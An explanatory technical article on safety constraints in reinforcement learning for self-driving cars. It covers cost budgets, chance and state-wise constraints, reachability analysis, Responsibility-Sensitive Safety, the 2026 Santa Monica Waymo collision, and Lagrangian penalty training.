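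They then measured the same thing in policies trained with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report, the average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine also failed the looser test of keeping the overall average cost within the budget. The exception was constrained policy optimization on one task, which had an average cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. It also received only about a tenth of the reward that the best algorithms received on that task. This is clear evidence that a policy can pass on average and fail badly in its worst drives, but it is only one case, averaged over three training runs.

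When collisions are the only violations counted, a tail limit may add little to an ordinary budget. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, so every drive costs 0 or 1. If fewer than a tenth of drives end in a collision, the average cost over the worst tenth is ten times the overall average. Limiting the tail average to 0.01 is then the same as limiting the overall average to 0.001. A tail limit differs from an ordinary budget only when some violations cost more than others.

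### A limit on the chance of any violation

A third kind of constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a drive:

P(h(sₜ) > 0 for at least one step t) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.01, on average at least 99 of every 100 drives must be free of violations. Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps of a drive together.

It is easy to confuse this with a limit on the probability at each step, which is far weaker. If a policy has a 0.0001 chance of a violation at each step and takes ten independent steps a second, it takes 36,000 steps in an hour. The chance of at least one violation in that hour is

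1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

To bring the hourly chance down to 1 per cent, the chance per step would have to be about 0.00000028.

Real steps are not independent, since a car that is too close now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. The same policy averages 3.6 unsafe steps an hour. If these always came in runs of 36 consecutive steps, there would be one run every ten hours on average, and the chance of a violation in any given hour would be at most 10 per cent. We therefore can't infer much about the risk over a whole drive from a per-step figure without also knowing how violations cluster.

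The budget also limits the chance of any violation, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this to show that the chance of any violation is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If each unsafe step counts as 1 against the budget, a budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1 per cent of drives contain a violation.

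Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a policy breaks the rule on one drive in 100, and each of those drives has 100 unsafe steps. The probability of a violation is 0.01 and the expected number of unsafe steps per drive is 1, so the policy satisfies a probability limit of 0.01 but exceeds a budget of 0.01 by a factor of 100. The budget is stricter in this case, so the order from loosest to strictest is only rough.

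The guarantee also depends on each violation having a cost of at least 1. Under the two-metre rule, with c = max(h, 0), coming one centimetre too close for one step has a cost of 0.01, so a policy could do this on every drive and stay within the budget. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues found that a discounted cost worked better in their experiments, and they calculate how much to tighten the budget to compensate for the discounting.

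A serious weakness of probability limits is that they ignore how bad a violation is. Once a drive contains one violation, further or worse ones don't count. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows how a policy can exploit this. In its simulations, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using as little effort as possible. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery, because failed trips took little effort and lowered the average. Since effort saved by failing has no value, the researchers then counted only the effort spent on successful trips, and the average effort on those trips fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations.

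Two imaginary policies show how much the choice of constraint matters. Both drive under the two-metre rule at ten steps a second, and their violations are measured by adding up the shortfall in metres at each step. On every drive, the encroaching policy passes one vehicle at 1.9 metres for two seconds, giving a total of 20 × 0.1 = 2. The crashing policy keeps its distance on 99 drives out of 100. On the other drive, it hits a car and stays against it for ten seconds, giving a total of 100 × 2 = 200, ignoring the approach. Both policies therefore average 2 per drive.

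| | Encroaching policy | Crashing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of drives | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of a violation on each drive | 100% | 1% |

A budget does not distinguish the encroaching policy from the crashing one. A tail limit of 5 allows only the encroaching policy, as most people would, whereas a probability limit of 5 per cent allows only the crashing one.

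### No violation at any step

The strictest form, and the only hard constraint of the four, is

h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t of every drive

Equivalently, the highest value of h during a drive must never be above zero. Researchers call this a state-wise constraint because it applies to each state separately. Neither of the two imaginary policies satisfies it.

A state-wise constraint can still be soft. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues define a state-wise constraint as one that keeps the cost at or below w at every step, where the designer chooses w. Zheng and colleagues call this constraint soft when w is above zero, since it tolerates small violations. That seems right for collisions, although a positive w does no harm if the designer has already built a large margin into h.

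A constraint labelled "state-wise" can also be a limit on an average. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for limiting the highest cost in a drive. The algorithm tracks the highest cost so far and, whenever a step exceeds it, records the increase. These increases sum to the highest cost of the whole drive, so the algorithm can use methods designed for limiting sums. However, it limits the average of this highest cost across drives. If the highest cost is 0 in 99 drives and 10 in the hundredth, the average is only 0.1. The paper states openly that it guarantees safety "in expectation". *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) tracks the highest cost in the same way but aims to keep it within its limit with high probability.

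Engineers can also write the hard constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Its building blocks are comparisons, such as whether the distance to the nearest obstacle is above some threshold, and operators such as "always" and "eventually". The requirement becomes

G(h(s) ≤ 0)

where G stands for "globally", meaning always. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, defines "always" as the denial of "eventually not", so one violation anywhere in a drive makes the whole statement false.

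The logic also gives each drive a score, called its robustness. For an "always" statement, this is the smallest margin at any moment of the drive, as in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). Under the two-metre rule, a drive that comes no closer than 2.3 metres scores 0.3, and one that comes within 1.9 metres scores −0.1. "Always not colliding" means the same as the state-wise constraint, but the logic makes it easier to add rules with deadlines, such as restoring a safe gap within three seconds of a cut-in.

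### What a budget of zero implies

The soft and hard forms are equivalent when the limit on expected total cost is zero. If cost is never negative and its expected total is zero, then with probability one the policy commits no violations.

To prove this, take any positive number k. Drives that cost at least k contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the average. No drive has a negative cost, so the other drives cannot cancel any of this contribution. Therefore

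k × P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] = 0

and P(C ≥ k) must be zero for every positive k. Any drive with a positive cost has a cost of at least 1, or at least 1/2, or at least 1/3, and so on. Each of these events has probability zero, and so does the whole sequence of them combined. The total cost is therefore zero with probability one. Since C is a sum of costs that are never negative, each c(sₜ) must also be zero, which means that h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step.

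The converse holds because a policy that never commits a violation never incurs a cost. Castellano and colleagues use the same equivalence for damage that is either 0 or 1 at each step. The equivalence also holds with discounting if the discount factor is above zero, because a positive cost multiplied by a positive factor is still positive.

All four forms are equivalent when the allowance is zero and differ only when it is positive. If the worst tenth of drives have an average cost of zero, every drive has zero cost with probability one. If the probability of any violation is zero, the state-wise constraint holds with probability one.

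The proof relies on the max in the definition of cost. If the cost were simply h, it would be negative whenever the car left a gap of more than two metres, and a policy could offset a crash by leaving large gaps for the rest of the drive. The average cost could then be zero or negative despite many collisions.

"With probability one" also refers only to the drives the model can produce. If no simulated pedestrian ever steps out from behind a bus, a policy can have an expected cost of zero in the simulator and still hit a real pedestrian who does.

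The zero-budget problem is still hard to solve despite this result. The feasible region is the set of states from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation, and no policy can satisfy the constraint from a state outside it. Zheng and colleagues point out that even inside the region, a neural network's estimate of future cost will rarely be exactly zero, which is one reason the usual training algorithm works poorly with a budget of zero.

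### Choices hidden in the safety function

A proof that h never rises above zero is only as good as the definition of h. Two developers who define h differently could both prove zero violations and mean very different things by it.

One choice is whether h measures contact or clearance. If h is positive only when the car touches something, the encroaching policy in the table has no violations. This matches the everyday meaning of "collision", but a learning algorithm gets no warning because the cost stays at zero until impact. Measuring clearance gives an earlier signal. The driving planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) measures how far the actual gap falls short of the required one. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a layered cost with two thresholds, so that a robot is penalized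 before it hits anything.

A fixed clearance can be impossible to keep in some situations and too small in others. A car on a narrow street lined with parked vehicles will constantly break a two-metre rule without endangering anyone, and under a hard constraint it could not use the street. At 130 km/h, two metres behind the car ahead is dangerously close. A sensible clearance therefore has to depend at least on speed and direction. "Zero violations" then means that the car obeyed a particular formula for safe distances, and someone still has to show that obeying the formula prevents collisions.

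Deciding whether h should cover all contact or only contact the car caused is harder. Whether two vehicles are touching depends only on the present state, but who caused the contact depends on what happened before. A car that has just been hit from behind may have been waiting at a red light, or it may have braked sharply for no reason a few seconds earlier. The state at the moment of impact could be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the designer has to add some of the car's history to the state, such as its recent speeds and lane changes.

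Building preventability into h would also require a simulator to run the reference driver whenever a collision occurred. Regulation 157's two models give different results for the cut-in at 24 metres, so a proof of zero violations under one would not establish zero violations under the other.

Excluding collisions that others cause also removes any penalty for failing to avoid them. A policy trained this way might drive into a car that had run a red light, even with ample time to brake. Regulation 157 requires more than that. A reasonable compromise is to apply a hard constraint to collisions the car could have prevented and a separate budget to the rest.

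The weight given to severity matters under a budget but not under a hard constraint. Under a hard constraint, only the sign of h matters, so multiplying h by 1,000 whenever the other party is a pedestrian would not change which policies satisfy it. Under a budget, the same change would make the policy far more careful around pedestrians. If every collision counts as 1, a scraped bumper and a death count equally, and a policy can cause more deaths and still meet the budget by causing fewer scrapes.

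A designer who agrees with Vision Zero could instead make h positive only when the impact is fast enough to cause death or serious injury. The hard constraint would then forbid serious harm but allow minor contact. This would permit the roundabout with its many small crashes, but without a second constraint it would also let a car nudge pedestrians out of its way at walking pace.

Severity also matters once a collision is unavoidable. Every available action then violates the hard constraint, so the sign of h can't be used to choose between them. If h is 1 for any contact, braking before hitting a wall doesn't reduce the violation. If h rises with impact speed, the policy can still choose the action with the smallest violation.

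## Finding the states from which a collision can still be avoided

A car is driving towards a wall at 50 km/h and is 10 metres away. It has not hit anything, so a safety function h that measures contact is negative and the cost is zero. But even if the car brakes at once at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 12 metres to stop, or 19 if the brakes take half a second to act. The crash is already certain, but checking only for current contact does not detect this.

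*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) gives the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama's definition of an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot eventually collides with something, whatever it does. If collisions are the only violations, all other states make up the feasible region, from which at least one policy can avoid all future violations. To never collide, a car must therefore stay in the feasible region. This requirement is more useful than a ban on collisions because the car can check it while there is still time to act.

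### The value of a state

Engineers can find the feasible region with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method named after the kind of differential equation it solves. It gives every state s a value:

V(s) = min over all policies of [ max over all future steps t of h(sₜ) ]

For a given policy, the inner part is the highest h reached on a drive from s. The outer part picks the policy that makes this value lowest, so V(s) is the smallest worst-case violation any policy can achieve from s. The state is feasible if V(s) is zero or less, because some policy then obeys the rule for the rest of the drive. Otherwise, every policy eventually breaks the rule.

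The value V also makes it easier to train with a cost budget of zero, which a network's estimates rarely match exactly. V can be negative, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so the estimate for a state well inside the feasible region stays below zero even if it is somewhat off.

For the car and the wall, a little algebra gives the exact answer. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the hardest possible braking, and let h = −d. Treat the wall as a line painted across the road, so that a car can overrun it and h becomes the length of the overrun. No policy can lose speed faster than b, so none can stop in less than v²/(2b). Full braking from the start achieves exactly that distance, and h is highest where the car comes to rest. Therefore

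V(d, v) = v²/(2b) − d

and the state is feasible when d is at least v²/(2b). At 50 km/h with 8 m/s² of braking, the value is about 2.1 at 10 metres from the wall and −2.9 at 15 metres. A delay of ρ seconds before the brakes act adds vρ to the distance needed.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop, four times as much as at 50 km/h. On a wet road that halves the available braking, it needs 96 metres. The boundary of the feasible region therefore depends on the weather, and a car that overestimates its grip will also overestimate how many states are safe.

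The cut-in formula in UN Regulation 157 is a boundary of this kind. Multiplying its time threshold by the difference in speed, v, gives a gap of v²/12 + 0.35v. This gap is the edge of the feasible region for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay.

Steering enlarges the region. A car that must move two metres sideways to clear an obstacle needs about 0.8 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². At 100 km/h, it travels 23 metres in that time, less than half its stopping distance. The reference drivers in Regulation 157 can only brake, so a collision may be classed as unpreventable even if a swerve into an empty lane would have prevented it.

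A hard swerve can also make the car slide. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety function that combines the overlap between car and obstacle with a measure of whether the car is losing stability. The function takes a smooth maximum of the two, which is always slightly higher than the larger value and so errs towards caution. A swerve that misses the obstacle but sends the car into a spin therefore counts as a violation.

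### Learning the value

A car that can steer along a curved road has no such simple formula for V. A computer has to build the value up from the relation between each state and the next. The worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst still to come, so

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. A program could start with a guess for every state and keep replacing the left side with the right.

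This can fail even for a car parked permanently five metres from the wall. Its state never changes and h is −5, so V should be −5. But if the first guess is 3, the update gives max{−5, 3} = 3, and no number of repetitions will correct it. In mathematical terms the update is not a contraction, which means that repeating it does not steadily shrink the gap between a wrong guess and the right answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on the safety of humanoid robots, describes the standard remedy, which Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. It adds a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

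V(s) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over actions a of V(s′) }

With γ = 0.99, the guess for the parked car moves from 3 to 2.92, then 2.84. It drops below zero after 47 updates and settles at −5. One can think of γ as the probability that the drive continues for another step. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one.

According to the 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, discounting guarantees that temporal-difference learning converges to a single answer. This method adjusts each state's estimate towards the estimate for the next state. The guarantee is strongest when the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state. When a neural network replaces the table, training may converge to wrong values or not converge at all.

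The discount also introduces an error that can make unsafe states look safe. Each update mixes in some of the present h, which is never higher than the worst h still to come, so the discounted value can't exceed the true one and may fall well below it. For the car 10 metres from the wall, the true value is 2.1. With ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives about 1.3, which still marks the state as infeasible. A factor of 0.9 gives about −3.2, which would class the state as safe even though a crash is certain. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update designed to preserve the boundary between feasible and infeasible states.

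### The cost of more variables

Before neural networks, people usually computed V at every point of a grid and stored the values. In the wall example, 100 distances and 100 speeds make 10,000 points, which a computer can handle easily. But each additional variable multiplies the number of points by 100. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables.

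Describing a car that may skid takes at least six state variables: two for its position and one each for its heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A pedestrian adds four more, for position and velocity in two directions. With 100 grid points per variable, each added variable makes the grid 100 times larger, so one car and one pedestrian need 10²⁰ points, or 100 million terabytes at one byte per point.

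One way round this is to split the system into parts and solve each separately. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews several such methods. They require the system to have a suitable structure, and a car swerving round a cyclist while its tyres lose grip does not obviously have one.

The other way is to use a neural network to estimate V for unvisited states. Jiang and colleagues did this with recordings of a real car driven at its limits. On slippery surfaces, both in simulation and with a real vehicle, their policy reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the methods they compared it with. But the network only approximates the boundary of the states where hard safety is possible. They also trained the policy with the learned value as a cost in a constrained Markov decision process, so the value served as a soft constraint.

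### What other road users might do

Unlike a wall, a moving obstacle requires the designer to decide what it might do next. Bansal and colleagues set out the strictest answer, which treats safety as a game between the car and an opponent that stands for everything the car does not control. The car tries to stay out of unsafe states, and the opponent, which knows the car's current action before choosing its own, tries to push it into them. A state is feasible only if the car can stay safe against the worst possible opponent. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted update for the same game, in which the car takes its best action against the worst disturbance at each step.

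If other drivers can do anything physically possible, there is hardly any state in traffic from which the car is guaranteed to be able to avoid a collision. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that swerves abruptly into the car's path, leaving it no way to avoid a crash. Any vehicle in the next lane could do this at any moment. A designer who wants the car to drive in traffic must therefore assume that other drivers will not do certain things, and the guarantee holds only while that assumption is true.

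Analysts who study a crash afterwards don't have to predict what everyone will do, because they already know. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) identifies the moment when a collision became unavoidable by searching for an escape path while the other vehicles follow their recorded movements. This is useful for judging a warning system, but the search uses information about the future that the car did not have on the road.

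*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into a car's path, uses a simpler test. It counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path could prevent it within four seconds. With a look-ahead time of half a second, 22 per cent of the samples in one dataset and 28 per cent in another met this condition. No samples met it at longer look-ahead times. The test leaves out steering, so it may count some collisions as unavoidable that a swerve would have avoided.

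The horizon, which is how far ahead in time a method checks, must also be at least as long as the car takes to stop. If the car 10 metres from the wall brakes fully, it travels 9.9 metres in the first second. A check with a one-second horizon would pass the state as safe, and the car would hit the wall about two hundredths of a second later. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a longer horizon could reduce the chance of a collision, but the backup safety controller then took over much more often.

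### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a way to avoid both the enormous grid and the unlimited opponent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which sets limits on what a car may reasonably expect of others and derives safe distances from those limits. Its five informal rules are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, avoid cutting in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident that the car can avoid without causing another. Regulation 157 contains a duty much like the last rule.

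The best-known part is the following distance. Suppose a car at speed v_r follows another at speed v_f. In the worst case, the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at b_max. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond and may even accelerate at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking it guarantees. The minimum safe gap is

v_r ρ + a ρ²/2 + (v_r + a ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

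or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance covered during the response, the next is the following car's braking distance, and the last is the lead car's.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and a lead car that brakes at up to 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. This is close to the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. If the following car can guarantee 8 m/s², about 13 metres is enough. The choice of numbers also determines how much traffic a road can carry, as in this comparison for cars 4.5 metres long:

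| Own guaranteed braking | Lead car's hardest braking | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,600 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13 m | 4,200 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 65 m | 1,000 |

The proof that the following car never hits the lead car is short. Two cars can't collide without first coming closer than the safe gap. When they reach that gap, the following car still has just enough room for the prescribed response, which is to accelerate no harder than a for ρ seconds and then brake at b_min or more. The model defines the safe gap so that this response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the following car has stopped. A stopped car must wait until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small.

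If every driver follows the rules and stays within the assumptions, nobody collides, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". The rules also take little computation, because the car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. Ten neighbours require ten calculations, whereas ten more road users on a grid would add about forty variables.

Because of this simplicity, RSS does not find the whole feasible region. If the guaranteed braking is 4 m/s², it classifies a gap of 30 metres as dangerous, although a car that can brake at 8 m/s² could still stop in time. This caution is reasonable, since the guarantee has to hold with worn tyres as well as new ones.

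Mobileye's researchers promise that a car following RSS will never cause an accident, but they do not claim that it will never be in a collision. They give the example of a car surrounded by vehicles on a multi-lane road, which can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it. They say that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes the RSS guarantee as covering the next one or two seconds.

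The guarantee depends on the values assumed in it, such as how hard the lead car can brake. If a car keeps the 13-metre gap and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the following car could hit it at up to about 32 km/h. Under the model's definitions, the following car still responded properly and is not to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to choose the parameters. This seems right, since a company that chose its own could shorten its following distances by assuming that other drivers brake gently.

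The formula also requires b_min to be no greater than b_max. Otherwise the cars may be closest while both are still moving, so comparing where they stop can miss a collision. For example, suppose a car doing 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind one doing 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². With no response delay, the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres, but the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres before their speeds match. A designer who relies on an automated car's excellent brakes could easily violate this condition.

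*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises another criticism, that RSS states its rules without formal logic, so nobody can derive what they jointly imply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this by translating the rules for driving along a lane into the language of a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and proving that no collisions occur. The proof does not cover sideways movement, which includes the cut-ins that cause so much trouble for Regulation 157.

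RSS also assumes that the car knows where everything is. It handles sensor errors separately, with a target of at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving. The hard constraint therefore covers only the car's decisions, and a soft constraint covers the information behind them. Later work listed in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds perception uncertainty to the model and calibrates its parameters on recordings of human driving.

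### Hidden road users and the Santa Monica collision

Even perfect sensors can't see through a parked van, so a child standing behind one is part of the true state but not of the state the car observes. To stay in the feasible region, the car has to be able to avoid hitting anyone who could be hidden there.

This sets a limit on speed. Suppose a child comes into view and reaches the car's path T seconds later. The car avoids hitting the child if it has already gone by or if it can stop first. One of these is possible wherever the child appears, provided that

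v ≤ 2b(T − ρ)

With braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car can travel at up to 46 km/h and still avoid a child who takes one second to reach its path after coming into view, but at only 17 km/h if the child takes half a second. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in half a second, roughly the space between a row of parked cars and a passing one. Someone also has to choose the top running speed to assume for a hidden child, and a high enough figure would bring traffic on most residential streets almost to a halt.

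At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says that she got out of a queued car and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the robotaxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact.

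These figures allow a rough estimate of the speed from which the car could have stopped. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph at 8 m/s² takes 3.2 metres, and a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking adds 1.5 metres, so the car had about 4.7 metres. It could have stopped in that distance from about 16 mph with the same delay and braking. The estimate barely depends on the delay, because a longer delay implies that the girl was further away when she appeared. Any delay up to half a second gives a speed between 15.9 and 16.3 mph.

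The car was therefore about 1 mph too fast to stop in time. It had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier, and at 15 mph it would have stopped about half a metre short of her.

This estimate is rough because Waymo's statement gives neither the actual delay nor the actual braking, and it leaves out the time brakes take to reach full force. A slower car would also have arrived later, when the girl would have been somewhere else, perhaps already across or directly in front of it. The estimate also uses hindsight. The car could not have known that 16 mph would be slow enough, since a child who appeared a metre closer would have required a lower speed.

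According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that driver braked as hard as the car did, the difference in impact speed corresponds to braking about a quarter of a second later. Waymo's statement does not name the model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the company's test method, which uses a reference driver whose response times come from people who had their eyes on the road. Waymo can adjust how quickly this driver responds, and it sets a faster response for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles. Waymo employees also helped to write *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a newer model of how people avoid collisions. None of this makes the 14 mph figure wrong, but Waymo produced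 it and uses it to defend its own car.

When the comparison begins matters more. Waymo puts the human in the same place, at the same speed, when the girl appears. By then the state was probably already infeasible for the car, and even more so for a person. Philip Koopman argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and so would never have needed to brake in a panic. On the figures above, a person who reacted a quarter of a second later than the car could have stopped in time only from about 13 mph or less. Whether the collision was preventable thus depends on whether the reference driver takes over when the child appears or further back up the street. Koopman's earlier starting point seems better, because approaching slowly is a driver's main way to avoid hitting people they can't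 see.

The car did fairly well by the standard of Vision Zero, since it hit the girl at a speed that rarely causes serious injury, but the collision would still violate a zero-collision requirement.

Federal investigators are examining how the car approached the scene as well as how it braked. NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the time of day, the nearby school and the children around it. It later asked how Waymo identifies school zones and detects groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB, in a separate investigation, had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. A Reuters article published in The Straits Times in November, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, mentioned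 both investigations but reported no outcome for either.

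## Training a driving policy with a soft constraint

Even when the safe states are known, researchers still need a policy that stays in them. Most train one in a simulator and set the penalty for violations high enough that the policy usually scores better by avoiding them.

### A fixed penalty for collisions

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a collision happens. Suppose a car is stuck behind a tractor on a country road. Overtaking would earn it 2 points by saving time, but there is a 1 per cent chance of hitting an oncoming car. With a penalty of 100, the expected gain from overtaking is

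2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1

A policy that maximises expected reward therefore overtakes, although few people would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a head-on crash to get past a tractor. Overtaking lowers the expected reward only if the crash penalty exceeds 2/0.01 = 200.

Raising the penalty only lowers the risk threshold for overtaking. With a penalty of 10,000, the policy still overtakes whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 5,000. No finite penalty prevents every overtake if some carry a small enough risk.

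With an enormous penalty, the policy may learn to stay parked, which is safe but useless. Training also becomes erratic. If the penalty is a million points and each batch contains 1,000 drives, one collision lowers the average reward by 1,000 points, or 500 times what an overtake earns. How good a policy looks then depends almost entirely on whether its batch happened to include a rare crash.

How high the penalty can go before a policy loses much of its reward also varies from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed penalties, from 0.3 to 1,000 per unit of cost, on five simulated navigation and movement tasks. The highest penalty at which policies still earned more than 75 per cent of the reward they earned without a penalty was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two, so a designer can't safely reuse a penalty from another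 task.

Penalties in driving research can be surprisingly small. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, a simulated car crossing an intersection without traffic lights gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for a collision. There are smaller terms for smoothness, progress and keeping a distance. Leaving those aside, a car that would otherwise never get across gains from a dash with a 40 per cent chance of a crash, because 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that simply maximises reward, ended 21 per cent of its drives in a collision or other safety violation. (The "soft" in its name has nothing to do with soft constraints.)

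The main drawback of a fixed penalty is that nobody can predict what collision rate it will produce. A designer who wants at most one collision in 10,000 drives has to guess a penalty, train a policy, count the collisions and guess again.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method automates this guessing. The designer chooses the cost budget *d*, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty until the policy meets it. The penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the combined score is

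L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

where E[R] is the average total reward per drive and E[C] the average total cost. Training looks for the policy that makes L as high as possible and the multiplier, never below zero, that makes it as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, raising λ lowers the score, so the price goes up. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of drives with the current policy.
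2. Estimate the average cost per drive.
3. Update the policy to increase E[R] − λE[C].
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose every drive offers one chance to overtake the tractor, each collision counts as 1, and the budget is 0.004 collisions per drive. The multiplier starts at 155 and the step size is 5,000. For simplicity, assume the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier.

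| Update | λ | Expected gain from overtaking | What the policy does | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 2 − 1.55 = 0.45 | Overtakes | 0.01 | 5,000 × 0.006 = +30 | 185 |
| 2 | 185 | 2 − 1.85 = 0.15 | Overtakes | 0.01 | 5,000 × 0.006 = +30 | 215 |
| 3 | 215 | 2 − 2.15 = −0.15 | Stays behind | 0 | 5,000 × (−0.004) = −20 | 195 |

The multiplier has risen above 200, the value at which overtaking stops being worthwhile for the policy, and then fallen back below it. It then moves to 225, 205 and 185, and repeats the same five values indefinitely. The policy overtakes in two of every five rounds, so its average collision rate over the cycle is 0.004, exactly the budget. But two of the five policies cause two and a half times as many collisions as the budget allows, and the other three never overtake. The procedure never finds the best policy, which overtakes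 on 40 per cent of drives.

A neural network changes gradually, which smooths these jumps but adds a delay. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is falling quickly, so it peaks just as the policy gets back within budget. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier gradually falls, and the violations return. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a widely recognised problem.

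With a small budget, the multiplier comes back down more slowly after a rise. Cost can't fall below zero, so one update can lower the multiplier by at most ηd, which is 20 in the example, but a batch with several crashes can raise it by far more. If the budget is zero, the multiplier can never fall, so one unlucky batch makes the policy permanently more cautious.

Control engineers know this pattern from heating systems that respond only to the accumulated error in temperature. In 2020 Adam Stooke and colleagues borrowed the usual remedy, a PID controller, which also responds to the present error and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that also estimates the disturbances that push the cost off target and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. It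 oscillated less than the earlier methods in simulation, but its developers have not yet tried it on a real robot.

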